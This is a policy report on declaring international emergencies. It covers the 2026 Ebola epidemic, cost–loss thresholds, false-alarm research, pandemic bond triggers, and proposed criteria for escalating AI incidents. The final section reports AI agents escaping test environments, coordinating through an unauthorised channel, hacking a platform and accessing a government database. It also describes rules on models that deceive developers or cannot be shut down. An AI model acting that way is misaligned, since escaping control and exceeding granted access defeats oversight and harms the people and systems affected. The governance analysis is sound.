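Weak contact tracing is the most direct explanation. To stop Ebola without a vaccine, health workers list everyone a patient may have infected and check on them for 21 days, so that they can isolate anyone who falls ill. Kabasele and colleagues compared the response with the levels they think necessary to end the outbreak. In the three weeks to 21 August, teams listed about 11 contacts for each patient, against a target of at least 20. They reached 82% of the listed contacts each day. But in July, the last month with data, only 15% to 20% of new patients had been listed as contacts,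 against a target of more than 90%, so most of the spread was among people the teams were not monitoring.

Many patients also never reached a treatment centre. In August, 59% of confirmed deaths occurred outside treatment centres, often at home, where relatives can catch the virus while nursing the sick or preparing a body for burial. The share was 63% in the three weeks before the WHO's mid-November report. Possible reasons include full treatment centres and fear of them.

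Armed conflict makes all of this harder, and WHO calls insecurity the greatest obstacle to expanding the response. But conflict can't be the whole explanation, because the 2018–2020 epidemic struck the same provinces, also during a conflict, and ended after about 3,470 cases. Responders then had an effective vaccine. In May 2026, the most promising candidate against Bundibugyo was six to nine months from being ready for a trial. It was November before WHO's expert groups recommended testing vaccines designed for this virus, in a trial already under way in Congo, according to WHO's *Two new candidate vaccines to join Ebola trial as treatment research advances* (2026). Later that month, the Emergency Committee was still asking for faster trials, as Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026) reported.

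The effect of aid cuts is harder to establish. Völkerrechtsblog reports that the United States cancelled about 80% of its development agency's global health awards, and that thousands of community health workers who had watched for outbreaks lost their jobs. Losing them could well have delayed detection, but nobody has shown how many worked in Ituri or what they would have noticed. Tedros had reason to blame the cuts, since his organisation had lost American money, but he declined to. He said that it would be "very difficult to associate it with funding alone", and pointed out that laboratories had used the wrong test, not run out of tests.

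Nobody knows how much larger the epidemic would have been after a slower declaration, because no comparable Bundibugyo epidemic had a later declaration. The nearest comparison is the 2018–2020 Ebola epidemic, which was less than a third as large even though Tedros took far longer to declare an emergency. The vaccine used in that epidemic explains the difference far better than the date of the declaration does.

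### Uganda under the same declaration

Uganda faced the same virus, also without a vaccine and under the same PHEIC, but its outbreak ended on 27 August after 20 confirmed cases. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) commended Uganda's government for controlling its outbreak quickly and described the growth of the outbreak in Congo as a "grave concern".

Osborne and colleagues checked the plans and laws that Uganda and Congo had in place when the outbreak began against 52 things a prepared country should provide for, such as surveillance, isolation beds and trained staff. Uganda's documents covered 47 of them and Congo's covered 38. The larger difference was in detail, as about 32% of Uganda's provisions named concrete actions, responsible institutions, deadlines and resources, compared with 15% of Congo's. In 2023, outside evaluators had also scored both countries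 on a scale from 1 to 5, and Uganda averaged 2.75 to Congo's 1.63.

Congo issued a good response plan within two weeks of declaring the outbreak, and 57% of its provisions were that specific. But a new plan could not make up for missing response capacity. Congo's standing emergency plan lists 188 rapid response teams as required and none as available.

These findings warrant some caution. The researchers could not trace 22 of the 58 sources in their first version to any published document, so they removed those sources and redid the analysis. They also warn that comparing documents cannot establish why the outbreaks took different courses. Preparedness scores did not predict how countries coped with COVID-19, and two countries are too few to overturn that result.

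The two countries' situations also differed greatly. Uganda was not fighting a war in the affected area, and the virus had not spread undetected there for three months. Of its first 19 patients, 14 had caught the virus abroad, so investigators usually knew where to start looking. Even so, doctors confirmed the first case only after the patient had died, and four health workers caught the virus while trying to resuscitate another patient. But Uganda found most of its chains of infection while they were short, and it postponed the Martyrs' Day celebrations, which can draw two million people. Since one declaration covered both countries, the declaration cannot explain why Uganda had 20 cases and the other country had more than 12,000.

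### Travel bans and money

WHO advised every country to keep its borders open. The temporary recommendations in WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) advise against suspending flights from the affected countries or refusing entry to their travellers. WHO reasoned that closures push people onto unmonitored crossings and slow the delivery of help.

Several governments ignored this. Within days the United States barred travellers from Congo, Uganda and South Sudan on the basis of nationality, and Canada suspended immigration documents for residents of the same three countries for 90 days, citing the football World Cup. The United States also planned a quarantine centre for Americans on a Kenyan military base, but Kenya's High Court suspended the plan. Uganda stopped passenger transport across its border with Congo. Its confirmed cases still rose from nine on 29 May to 19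 by 11 June, most of them imported, although some of the infected travellers may have crossed before the suspension.

Article 43 of the IHR allows stricter measures only if they have a scientific basis and restrict traffic no more than necessary. Völkerrechtsblog argues persuasively that blanket bans are hard to reconcile with that test. Nationality is a poor guide to whether someone has been near an Ebola patient.

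Money came quickly, but not in the amounts the epidemic needed. By 20 May Tedros had approved $3.9 million from the contingency fund that WHO had lacked in 2014. The European Union gave €15 million in humanitarian aid and flew in 100 tonnes of supplies. Germany pledged about €160 million to Congo and Uganda over two years, though this was general development aid. The United States, the United Kingdom and the Gates Foundation also pledged money early. On 28 May, however, Africa CDC alleged that total pledges had shrunk from $500 million to $290 million within a week. The declaration probably helped to raise this money, but an Ebola outbreak with 246 suspected cases would have attracted donors anyway.

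The travel bans may do more lasting damage than the shortage of money, because the fast route requires the affected government to agree. Congo and Uganda agreed within two days of confirming the virus, and within days of the declaration their citizens could no longer enter the United States. The next government that WHO asks will know this and may refuse within the 48 hours it has to respond.

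## Where to set the threshold: the costs of delay and of false alarms

Declaring an emergency can lead to travel bans on the affected countries, as it did in May 2026, while waiting lets the outbreak grow. How sure a Director-General should be before declaring depends on how these two harms compare. Weather forecasters and economists use a standard method, the cost–loss rule, to make such comparisons, for example when deciding whether to salt a road before a possible frost.

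### The cost–loss rule

Suppose declaring an emergency costs C whether or not the emergency is real, and declaring a real one averts a loss of L. If the probability that the emergency is real is p, declaring averts a loss of p × L on average, so it is worthwhile when p is greater than C/L.

If a declaration has a cost of 1 and averts a loss of 20 when the emergency is real, the threshold is a 5% probability of an emergency. At exactly 5%, nineteen declarations in twenty are false alarms, but the policy still breaks even because the 20 units of loss averted by the other declaration equal the total cost of all twenty. A Director-General who applied the rule correctly would therefore look wrong in most borderline cases. The share of false alarms among all declarations would be lower, since some events would be well above the threshold.

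False alarms may also make people take the next declaration less seriously. If T is the damage each false alarm does to future trust, declaring is worthwhile when p × L is greater than C + (1 − p) × T, so p must exceed (C + T)/(L + T). The threshold rises from 5% to about 9.5% if T is 1, and to 24% if T is 5.

Missing a real emergency also reduces trust, as WHO learned after Ebola in 2014. If a miss loses 5 units of trust and a false alarm loses 1, the threshold is 2/26, or about 7.7%. People who worry about credibility often count only the trust lost to false alarms, which makes their threshold too high.

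So far the choice has been between declaring now and never declaring, but officials can also wait for better evidence. Suppose that waiting would settle whether the emergency is real. If it is not, waiting avoids the 2 units of harm from a false alarm (1 from the declaration and 1 from lost trust). If it is real, waiting allows extra damage, D. Declaring at once is better when p, the probability that the emergency is real, is greater than 2/(2 + D).

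The table assumes that a real epidemic causes 20 units of damage if the response begins today, and that the damage grows in proportion to the number of cases when the response begins.

| Growth in cases during the wait | Extra damage from waiting | Threshold for declaring now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2 | 50% |
| Twofold | 20 | 9.1% |
| Fourfold | 60 | 3.2% |
| Eightfold | 140 | 1.4% |

Officials can wait until an emergency is as likely as not if the hazard is slow, but they should act on a chance of a few per cent if it is fast. Reported Ebola cases in West Africa roughly quadrupled between early June and early August 2014, so on these invented costs a 4% chance that the emergency was real would have justified declaring it in June. In the table, officials also know for certain after waiting whether the emergency is real, which seldom happens in practice. If a week's delay brings only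 slightly better data, there is less reason to wait.

Nobody has reliable figures for C, L or T for a PHEIC, so the rule can't produce a real threshold, but it can show which facts matter. For example, L is the loss that *declaring* averts, not all the damage the disease does. Most governments did little in February 2020 after the COVID-19 declaration, so the declaration probably averted much less than the size of the pandemic suggests. If governments agree in advance on what they will do after a declaration, L rises and the threshold falls. But if those actions include buying vaccine that may not be needed, C rises as well.

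WHO's record suggests that Directors-General have used a high threshold. Critics have widely called only one of the nine PHEICs, H1N1, a false alarm, and that charge is doubtful. If WHO had been declaring emergencies when the probability of a real one was only 5% or 10%, there should have been several more false alarms. Their rarity could also mean that few events fall in the uncertain middle range, but the long arguments over MERS, Zika and mpox make that hard to believe.

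### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

The size of T is partly an empirical question, and most of the research on it concerns weather. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz published an influential book on the "cry wolf" effect in 1984. Researchers have since tested the effect most thoroughly on US tornado warnings, because the National Weather Service issues many of them and about three in four are false alarms.

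The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied whether American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 caused more deaths and injuries in areas with a higher false-alarm ratio, which is the share of warnings that no tornado followed. After controlling for the strength of the tornado and other influences, they found that an increase of one standard deviation in the ratio, a moderately large difference between areas, was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more expected injuries. This evidence is worrying because it concerns actual casualties, but it is indirect, since Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether people ignored the warnings. Areas with many false alarms may also differ in ways that their controls missed.

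Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, telephoned 804 residents within weeks of 17 weather events, most of which had produced tornadoes, and asked what they had done. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action, such as sheltering. However, a county's ratio did not predict how common its residents thought false alarms were.

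If residents do not notice that their county has more false alarms, it is hard to see how those alarms taught them to distrust warnings. They might have learned from the false alarms without being able to report it, or something else about those counties might explain residents' behaviour. The survey's response rate was also only 11%, and people meant different things by a false alarm, with 41% describing a forecast that did not come true and 35% a warning issued without good reason.

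A larger study found no such effect. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) ran four online surveys of 4,162 adults in the southeastern United States and matched their answers to five years of county warning records. Neither the actual false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people reported taking protective action. Respondents estimated the ratio at 39% on average, while the actual average for their counties was about 87%.

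Respondents who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to report acting on a warning. So were those who thought warnings were more accurate, which is odd if both answers measure trust. Perhaps people who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms and more accurate warnings, and also shelter more often. When asked how a false alarm would affect them, 58% said they would be more likely to follow later warnings, while 38% said they would second-guess them. People often describe themselves as more prudent than they are, so their reports of past behaviour deserve more weight than these predictions, although the reports rely on memory.

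Another weakness of the null result is that most counties had false-alarm ratios near the top of the scale, which makes it hard to detect what a much lower ratio would do. For about 30% of the survey responses, the county's ratio was 100%. Lim and colleagues also cite a 2017 study by Jauernic and van den Broeke, which found that people who perceived more false alarms were less likely to seek shelter, the reverse of their own result.

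Experiments can better separate cause from coincidence. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked participants to decide whether to salt a town's roads or risk ice over a series of simulated nights. Participants saw a forecast of the overnight low temperature and advice from a decision aid, and the researchers varied how often that advice was a false alarm. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that the experiment had 354 participants and found a significant cry-wolf effect of moderate size.

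Lim and colleagues nevertheless list this experiment among the evidence against a cry-wolf effect, because lowering the false-alarm ratio did not significantly improve compliance. Both descriptions can be right if many extra false alarms do damage but a small reduction does little good, in which case an agency gains little by becoming slightly more cautious about issuing warnings. The title of the InsuranceNewsNet article indicates that giving the probability along with the warning worked better. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance of ice is not proved wrong when none forms.

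Earlier studies of hurricanes and floods mostly found that false alarms had little or no effect, according to Trainor and colleagues. Ripberger and others (2015) found that both false alarms and missed tornadoes reduced people's trust in the National Weather Service, and with it their stated willingness to respond. This supports using the cost–loss rule in a way that counts lost trust as a harm of both false alarms and missed events.

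An agency usually cannot reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. Since about 2012, American forecasters have put more emphasis on avoiding false alarms, and they have detected a smaller share of tornadoes and given shorter notice. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, Simmons still saw merit in cutting false alarms because he and Sutter had linked them to casualties.

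Frequent false alarms probably reduce compliance somewhat, but the effect seems too small and unreliable to justify a very high threshold. Many people still respond to tornado warnings even though most are false. Malfunctions may do more harm than cautious forecasts. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes Carnation, a town in Washington State, where dam-failure sirens sounded repeatedly without cause. The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found "nobody's coming up". This is only one town's experience, but it shows how far trust can fall when alarms sound for no good reason.

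### From tornado warnings to global declarations

A household that heeds a tornado warning spends perhaps half an hour in a safe room, whereas governments that respond to a PHEIC have to spend money, change policies and sometimes take political risks. People may tolerate many false alarms when responding is easy but few when it is burdensome, so findings about households could understate how much false alarms damage governments' trust.

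Tornado warnings are also far more frequent than PHEICs. Counties in the surveys by Lim and colleagues had received an average of about 13 tornado warnings in five years. WHO has declared nine PHEICs in 17 years, for very different diseases, so governments have few chances to learn how reliable its declarations are. They may judge WHO by one or two memorable cases. A single conspicuous false alarm could therefore do more harm than the tornado research suggests, and a conspicuous success could do more good.

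Officials can usually establish within hours whether a tornado touched down, but the outcome of a PHEIC is much harder to judge. The National Weather Service also does not announce its false alarms to the public, as Trainor and colleagues point out, whereas the H1N1 declaration led to a parliamentary inquiry and an independent review.

Weather research mostly measures how the recipients of a warning change, but the organisation that issues it may also become more reluctant to warn after public criticism. *Lack of Cultural Competency in International Aid Responses* attributes part of WHO's hesitation over Ebola in 2014 to the H1N1 backlash, though the documents are weaker evidence for this than the paper suggests. If criticism does have this effect, T includes the harm done when a cautious Director-General declares later emergencies too late. The Director-General's reluctance affects more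 people than one household's decision to ignore a warning, because every country goes without the warning.

### Travel and trade restrictions as a cost of declaring

For an affected country, the largest immediate harm from a declaration often comes from how other countries respond. Tom Bollyky, who directs the Council on Foreign Relations' health programme, listed the measures taken during the 2014 Ebola outbreak at a July 2019 meeting, which the council published as *Trade, Traffic, and the Future of the International Health Regulations*. Most other African countries banned travel and trade from the worst-affected countries, and Australia and Canada turned down visa requests. All but two commercial airlines cancelled their flights to the area, and insurers refused to pay for rescue services there.

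These measures hurt the epidemic response as well as trade. Foreign health workers need flights to reach an epidemic, and some will not go if nobody can evacuate them. Restrictions can therefore increase the harm a declaration causes and reduce the loss it prevents, and both effects raise the threshold for declaring.

Only the additional restrictions that a declaration provokes belong in C. Some governments close their borders as soon as they hear of an outbreak, without waiting for a declaration, as Senegal did in March 2014. South Africa faced restrictions after being the first to report the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in 2021, when the PHEIC had already been in force for almost two years. Lists of bans and cancelled flights do not show how many of them a declaration caused.

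The costs and benefits of a declaration also fall on different countries. Suppose an affected country bears the full cost of 1 but receives only a quarter of the averted loss of 20, or 5, because most of the people protected live elsewhere. Its threshold is then 1/5, or 20%, compared with 5% for the world as a whole. Its government can therefore rationally oppose a declaration that is right for the world as a whole. Compensation would narrow this gap, which is why several reviews after Ebola proposed it.

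Fidler, who spoke at the same meeting, objected to treating travel and trade restrictions as a reason not to declare an emergency. He argued that if a Committee withholds a declaration because countries will break the IHR's rules on such restrictions, it concedes that those rules do not work. WHO's advisory group on infectious hazards had defended the refusals to declare an emergency over eastern Congo by arguing that preventing unnecessary restrictions was a major purpose of the IHR.

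Fidler has the better argument about remedies. A careful decision-maker should take into account any harm that restrictions do. But raising the threshold to avoid restrictions leaves other countries uninformed and gives governments no reason to behave better next time. It would be better to reduce the harm, either through compensation or by penalizing countries that impose unjustified bans. Governments have so far been unwilling to do much of either.

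### What explains the speed of past responses

If officials apply something like the cost–loss rule, they should respond faster to outbreaks that are more severe or threaten more people. Steven Hoffman and Sarah Silverberg looked for this pattern in a 2018 comparison of H1N1, Ebola in West Africa and Zika. They divided each delay into the part due to weak surveillance and the part due to slow political mobilisation after the outbreak was known.

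Slow mobilisation accounted for almost twice as much delay as poor surveillance, according to a summary by York University, where Hoffman works. H1N1 got the fastest response of the three diseases, although it was the least severe. Wider spread did not bring a faster response either. By the researchers' count, H1N1 had reached three countries when the emergency was declared, while Zika had reached 21. Responses came faster for new diseases, outside holiday periods and when Americans were infected. All three declarations came within days after the first infections among US citizens.

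Three outbreaks are too few to establish what causes delay, and Hoffman and Silverberg presented these patterns as hypotheses. Infections among Americans also tend to coincide with wider international spread, and the United States has many laboratories that can recognise a new virus, as they did with H1N1. Hoffman suggested that harm to US citizens may be a *necessary* condition for a global response. WHO declared the 2014 polio PHEIC without any American cases, which counts against that claim.

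The finding about mobilisation fits West Africa, where the decision delay was much longer than the detection delay, but not the 2026 epidemic, where almost all the delay was in detection.

The weak link between severity and speed is still a serious finding. Officials must use some threshold, even if they never state it, and in these cases the threshold seems to have depended partly on who was ill. One response is to write it down as a number.

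### The Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility

The World Bank tried this with the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility (PEF), which it launched in 2016 after the West African Ebola epidemic. Part of the facility was insurance, funded by investors who put up money in 2017, mainly by buying bonds. If an outbreak met a fixed set of conditions, the investors would lose some or all of their money, which would go to the world's poorest countries. If none did before July 2020, they would get their money back with interest. The insurance could pay up to $425 million across six groups of viruses.

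The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) gives the conditions for a coronavirus. The conditions on deaths and growth applied to countries eligible to borrow from the Bank.

| Measure | Condition |
| --- | --- |
| Cases | A running total of at least 250 |
| Deaths | At least 250 |
| Time | At least 12 weeks since the outbreak began |
| Confirmation | More than 20% of reported cases confirmed |
| Spread | At least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries |
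| Growth | Exponential growth in cases, as calculated by an outside firm |

An outbreak had to meet every condition at once. Each added condition reduces the risk of paying for a false alarm but can also block payment for a real emergency.

The pandemic bonds had a separate payout scale for Ebola, on which 250 deaths would release $45 million, Karin Strohecker reported for Reuters. The epidemic in eastern Congo had killed 2,169 people by the time GlobalCapital's *Pandemic bonds' failings don't invalidate ILS yet* appeared, but the bonds had paid nothing because too few people had died in any second country. A World Bank official explained that the bonds covered cross-border events.

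The insurance worked according to its terms. But the Bank had designed it after an epidemic that devastated three countries, and the next large one stayed almost entirely in one. A response that keeps Ebola from crossing a border also keeps such a policy from paying, however many people die in the first country.

Congo did receive help from the facility's other, smaller part, a "cash window" that a steering body could spend at its discretion. The cash window paid $11.4 million for an Ebola outbreak in 2018 and $50 million for the eastern Congo epidemic in 2019. Human judgement thus partly made up for the rule's failure, though with less money than the insurance might have provided.

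COVID-19 met all the conditions, but slowly. The growth condition was first satisfied on 31 March 2020. The calculation also needed data from the following week, so the firm's report is dated 16 April. The payout became public the next day, 78 days after WHO declared the PHEIC. On 27 April the facility's steering body divided $195.84 million among 64 countries, giving each between $1 million and $15 million. The last of the money arrived by 30 September, eight months after the declaration.

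According to the Center for Global Development, a brochure for the facility promised that the insurance would pay "within days of an outbreak". The 12-week condition alone made that impossible. An epidemic that doubles every week grows about 4,000-fold in 12 weeks. Even counting from 31 December 2019, when WHO first learned of the outbreak in Wuhan, the insurance could not have paid for COVID-19 before 24 March 2020.

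The World Bank pointed out that the poorest countries had only 4,653 reported cases, 0.62% of the world total, when the trigger was met, which makes the timing look early. Meenan, in *The future of pandemic financing*, replied that those cases came from 59 countries, so the signs of a severe international crisis had been clear much earlier. Reported cases were also a poor measure of how far the virus had spread in countries that could test few people.

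Meenan traces much of the trouble to the growth condition. The designers had a reason to wait, because early case counts are erratic and a longer period smooths them. The extra condition also made the insurance cheaper by making a payout less likely. But outsiders found the calculation hard to follow, and the rule was unsafe because the trigger might never have been met during the COVID-19 pandemic if reported cases had followed a slightly different path.

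Donors had paid $107.2 million in premiums, less than the facility paid out. That comparison makes the design look better than it was, because a pandemic on this scale happened to begin in the last months of a three-year policy.

### What makes a good trigger

Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan (2025), in *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response*, use the facility as their case study in a general framework for triggers. They want a trigger to have five qualities:

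- **Simple.** The people who rely on it can tell roughly when it will fire.
- **Transparent.** Everyone involved has the same data and can see the calculation.
- **Objective.** It uses things that people can measure reliably and consistently.
- **Verifiable.** An outsider can check whether the conditions have been met.
- **Preagreed.** The parties settle the terms before an event occurs.

By these standards, the PEF's criteria were agreed in advance and largely objective, but they were neither simple nor easy to verify. The definition of a PHEIC is also agreed in advance, and it is short, but nobody can measure "extraordinary", and the committees' inconsistent reasoning makes it hard to check whether an event qualifies.

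Madhav and colleagues recommend first stating clearly which events the trigger should catch and which it should ignore. The designers then calculate whether a draft trigger would have fired in past outbreaks, adjust it and test it again. They should also test it on invented outbreaks, because the next one may not resemble the last. Following this advice would have exposed the single-country problem if somebody had asked whether the insurance ought to pay in that case.

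Even a simple numerical threshold can be reached at the wrong time. In one of their examples, a policy pays out after 20 deaths from Nipah virus in South Asia. An outbreak infects 40 people, of whom 20 recover and 19 die within three weeks. The last patient dies a week later, which triggers the payment just as the outbreak ends. Investors would call this a false alarm, although the money could still cover the response and further surveillance. Deaths are easier to verify than most other measures, but they occur late in an outbreak.

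Confirmed cases are an earlier measure, but they appear only where a laboratory can confirm them, and the countries that most need the money are often poor ones with weak laboratories. In Ituri in May 2026, a trigger based on confirmed Ebola cases would not have been met while the local laboratory was using a test that could not detect the virus.

A trigger might also lead a government to hold back on costly control measures when a payout is near, though Madhav and colleagues think it more plausible that the prospect of money would encourage testing. Payments tied to a PHEIC may make officials more willing to declare one, or less. In 2024 Gavi, an organisation that buys vaccines for poorer countries, created a $500 million fund for use within days of such a declaration. Even if the money does not influence officials, others can suspect that it did, as happened with the vaccine contracts of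 2009.

### Rules or judgement

Madhav and colleagues want to keep some room for judgement alongside numbers. They argue that rules let people make a difficult decision calmly in advance, which saves time in a crisis and protects officials from political pressure. They also argue for flexibility, because early data are poor and each outbreak is different. WHO has relied almost entirely on judgement. *Conclusions & Recommendations* (2021), a law journal article, says there is "no mathematical formula [or] algorithm" for declaring a pandemic.

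One simple rule would require WHO to declare a PHEIC as soon as a dangerous new or rare disease had a confirmed case in a second country. Under this rule, WHO would have declared COVID-19 an emergency on 13 January 2020, when Thailand confirmed a case, 17 days earlier than it did. It would have declared the Ebola outbreak in eastern Congo an emergency in June 2019, about a month earlier than it did but still ten months after the outbreak was reported. The rule would also have required a declaration for MERS, which never became a pandemic.

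These are modest gains, and the rule, like the PEF, misses a large epidemic confined to one country. Adding a condition based on deaths would help with Congo but would bring back the delay. Each added condition also makes the rule longer and fits it more closely to past outbreaks. Most versions would have missed Zika, because the alarm was about birth defects, which a count of deaths would not have shown.

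Officials judged Zika well. With Ebola in West Africa and eastern Congo, they had plenty of information but judged badly because they were worried about how governments would react. A numerical threshold would have helped most in those two outbreaks, where the difficulty was political rather than scientific.

The cost–loss rule suggests that a fixed rule should trigger Emergency Committee meetings, while a person should still decide whether to declare an emergency. A meeting has very few downsides even if the alarm is false, so a fixed rule can safely require one when the probability of an emergency is very low. A declaration has greater downsides and depends on facts that nobody can list in advance, so a person should make it and give reasons. If a published number of cases had required a meeting in June 2014, WHO's staff would have had no decision to defend, and Guinea's government would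 have had much less reason to take offence.

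## Existing and proposed rules for escalating AI incidents

As of early December 2026, there is no international committee to advise on AI emergencies, and nobody has the power to declare an international one. A rule requiring such a committee to meet would be useful only if the committee existed and someone had the authority to act on its advice.

The WHO and the UN Security Council could already respond to some effects of an AI incident. If someone released a dangerous pathogen made with the help of AI, the WHO Director-General could declare a PHEIC, because the definition covers disease of any origin. The Security Council could call an AI incident a threat to international peace and security, as it did with Ebola in 2014. But any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution, including the United States and China, where most of the leading AI developers are based.

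### What companies must report, and to whom

A few governments require AI companies to report serious incidents, much as the IHR require countries to notify WHO. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) compares the American and European rules with China's.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of the most advanced models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
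| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Companies that have signed it, to the EU's AI Office | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Large developers, to state authorities | 72 hours |

The Code is voluntary, but companies that do not sign it must show in another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Article 73 of the Act sets separate reporting rules for AI systems in high-risk uses.

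SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and the second is a loss of control over a model. Both count only if someone dies or is injured as a result. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

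The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader. It covers death and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. An incident counts even if AI caused it indirectly, and under the Code a company can report one when the link to AI is only reasonably likely.

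These deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, so they do not help with incidents the company has not noticed. The reports go to one state or, in Europe, to one bloc, and none of the rules requires the recipient to warn the rest of the world.

China has added AI to its general system for handling emergencies. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, among the areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention". In September 2025 a national standards committee, TC260, issued guidelines for companies that offer generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and follow the four phases China uses for other emergencies: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. Zhang and colleagues, who want stricter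 requirements, think China's AI rules still deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems.

Most other countries have less in place. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information up to the end of August. About two-thirds had fairly stable arrangements for monitoring risks, but only about a quarter had such arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and fewer than 30% had them for notifying other countries and holding joint exercises. The organisation, which is based in Beijing, chose the countries for its own analysis, so the shares do not represent the whole world. Because 13 of the 24 are high-income countries, the shares probably overstate how prepared the world is.

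### Shutdown powers and UN talks in 2026

In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of its test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The UN's scientific panel on AI gave this account in September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

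Within weeks, members of Congress from both parties proposed an AI Kill Switch Act. It would require leading AI companies to build a shutdown switch and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it (Stan, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, 2026). The department could give the order only in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). By 23 November, California and Congress were discussing three proposals for emergency powers, but none had become law, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*.

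The British government turned down a similar power in September. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) summarises the government's argument that blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would achieve little if it remained available elsewhere. That is a good reason not to rely on a national switch, but it also makes international coordination look more necessary.

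The UN's new bodies discuss and assess AI but have no emergency powers. The scientific panel published a preliminary report in July. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments, companies, academics and civil society, first met that month, for two days, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026). Also in July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization. The chair of the accompanying conference called for "necessary international crisis-management mechanisms", which suggests that the new organisation does not yet provide them.

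On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Yoshua Bengio, the AI scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted accurate and rapid reporting and secure channels for sharing information about threats, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

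Two months later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with more openness about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The UN has received requests for a notification system but does not yet have one.

### Eight criteria for international escalation

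*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), by Gomez, Ball and colleagues, is the most detailed proposal for deciding which incidents to escalate internationally. They work with Arcadia Impact, which runs a taskforce on AI governance, and The Future Society, a policy organisation. They reviewed SB 53, the EU rules and incident systems from health, finance, cybersecurity, aviation and nuclear safety, and collected 27 possible criteria. They kept those that mattered to the decision, had a precedent elsewhere and seemed workable with the information likely to be available, and merged or dropped the rest.

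They dropped intent, for example, because it is seldom clear early on and countries must notify WHO of an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate. They also dropped novelty as a separate criterion, although one of the four questions countries answer under the IHR is whether an event is "unusual or unexpected".

An assessor applies the eight criteria in order. Depending on the results, the incident is escalated so that countries respond together, shared in an alert that offers information or help, or discarded.

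| Criterion | Result |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Was AI a causal factor? | Discard if clearly not; continue if uncertain |
| 2. Is the system in scope? | Continue; the proposal excludes no field |
| 3. Does an immediate trigger apply? | Escalate if so |
| 4. Is the incident part of a pattern? | If so, assess the combined harm |
| 5. Is the harm at level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | Escalate if so |
| 6. Does the harm, or its spread, cross borders? | Escalate or alert, depending on the details |
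| 7. Does irreversible harm have consequences in other countries? | Escalate if so |
| 8. Was there a near miss that could have caused level 4 or 5 harm, and could it recur elsewhere? | Alert if so; otherwise discard |

Any one of three immediate triggers is enough to escalate an incident before anyone has confirmed harm:

- An AI system has given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
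- The weights of a model that could greatly help people do harm have leaked, and nobody has confirmed that the leak is contained.
- The developer lacks a confirmed ability to intervene in, correct or shut down a system or a network of agents.

Gomez and colleagues took the idea partly from the IHR, under which a single case of smallpox requires notification. The second and third triggers are worded so that doubt counts in favour of escalation, so a company that does not know whether it can shut its system down has to escalate.

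For the fourth criterion, incidents form a pattern if they share a root cause and occur close together. The window is about 30 days for a shared technical cause such as the same model, 60 days for a similar use or group of users, and 90 days when different models show the same behaviour. The longer windows allow time for reports from separate companies to accumulate.

Under the sixth criterion, confirmed harm in two or more countries is enough to escalate. If harm has not yet reached a second country but is spreading along a path that crosses borders, the assessor escalates when containment needs action abroad or when the harm is irreversible. Otherwise, the assessor sends an alert. Read literally, the two-country rule would cover even minor harm to users. Since companies release most AI products in many countries at once, that rule could lead to a very large number of escalations.

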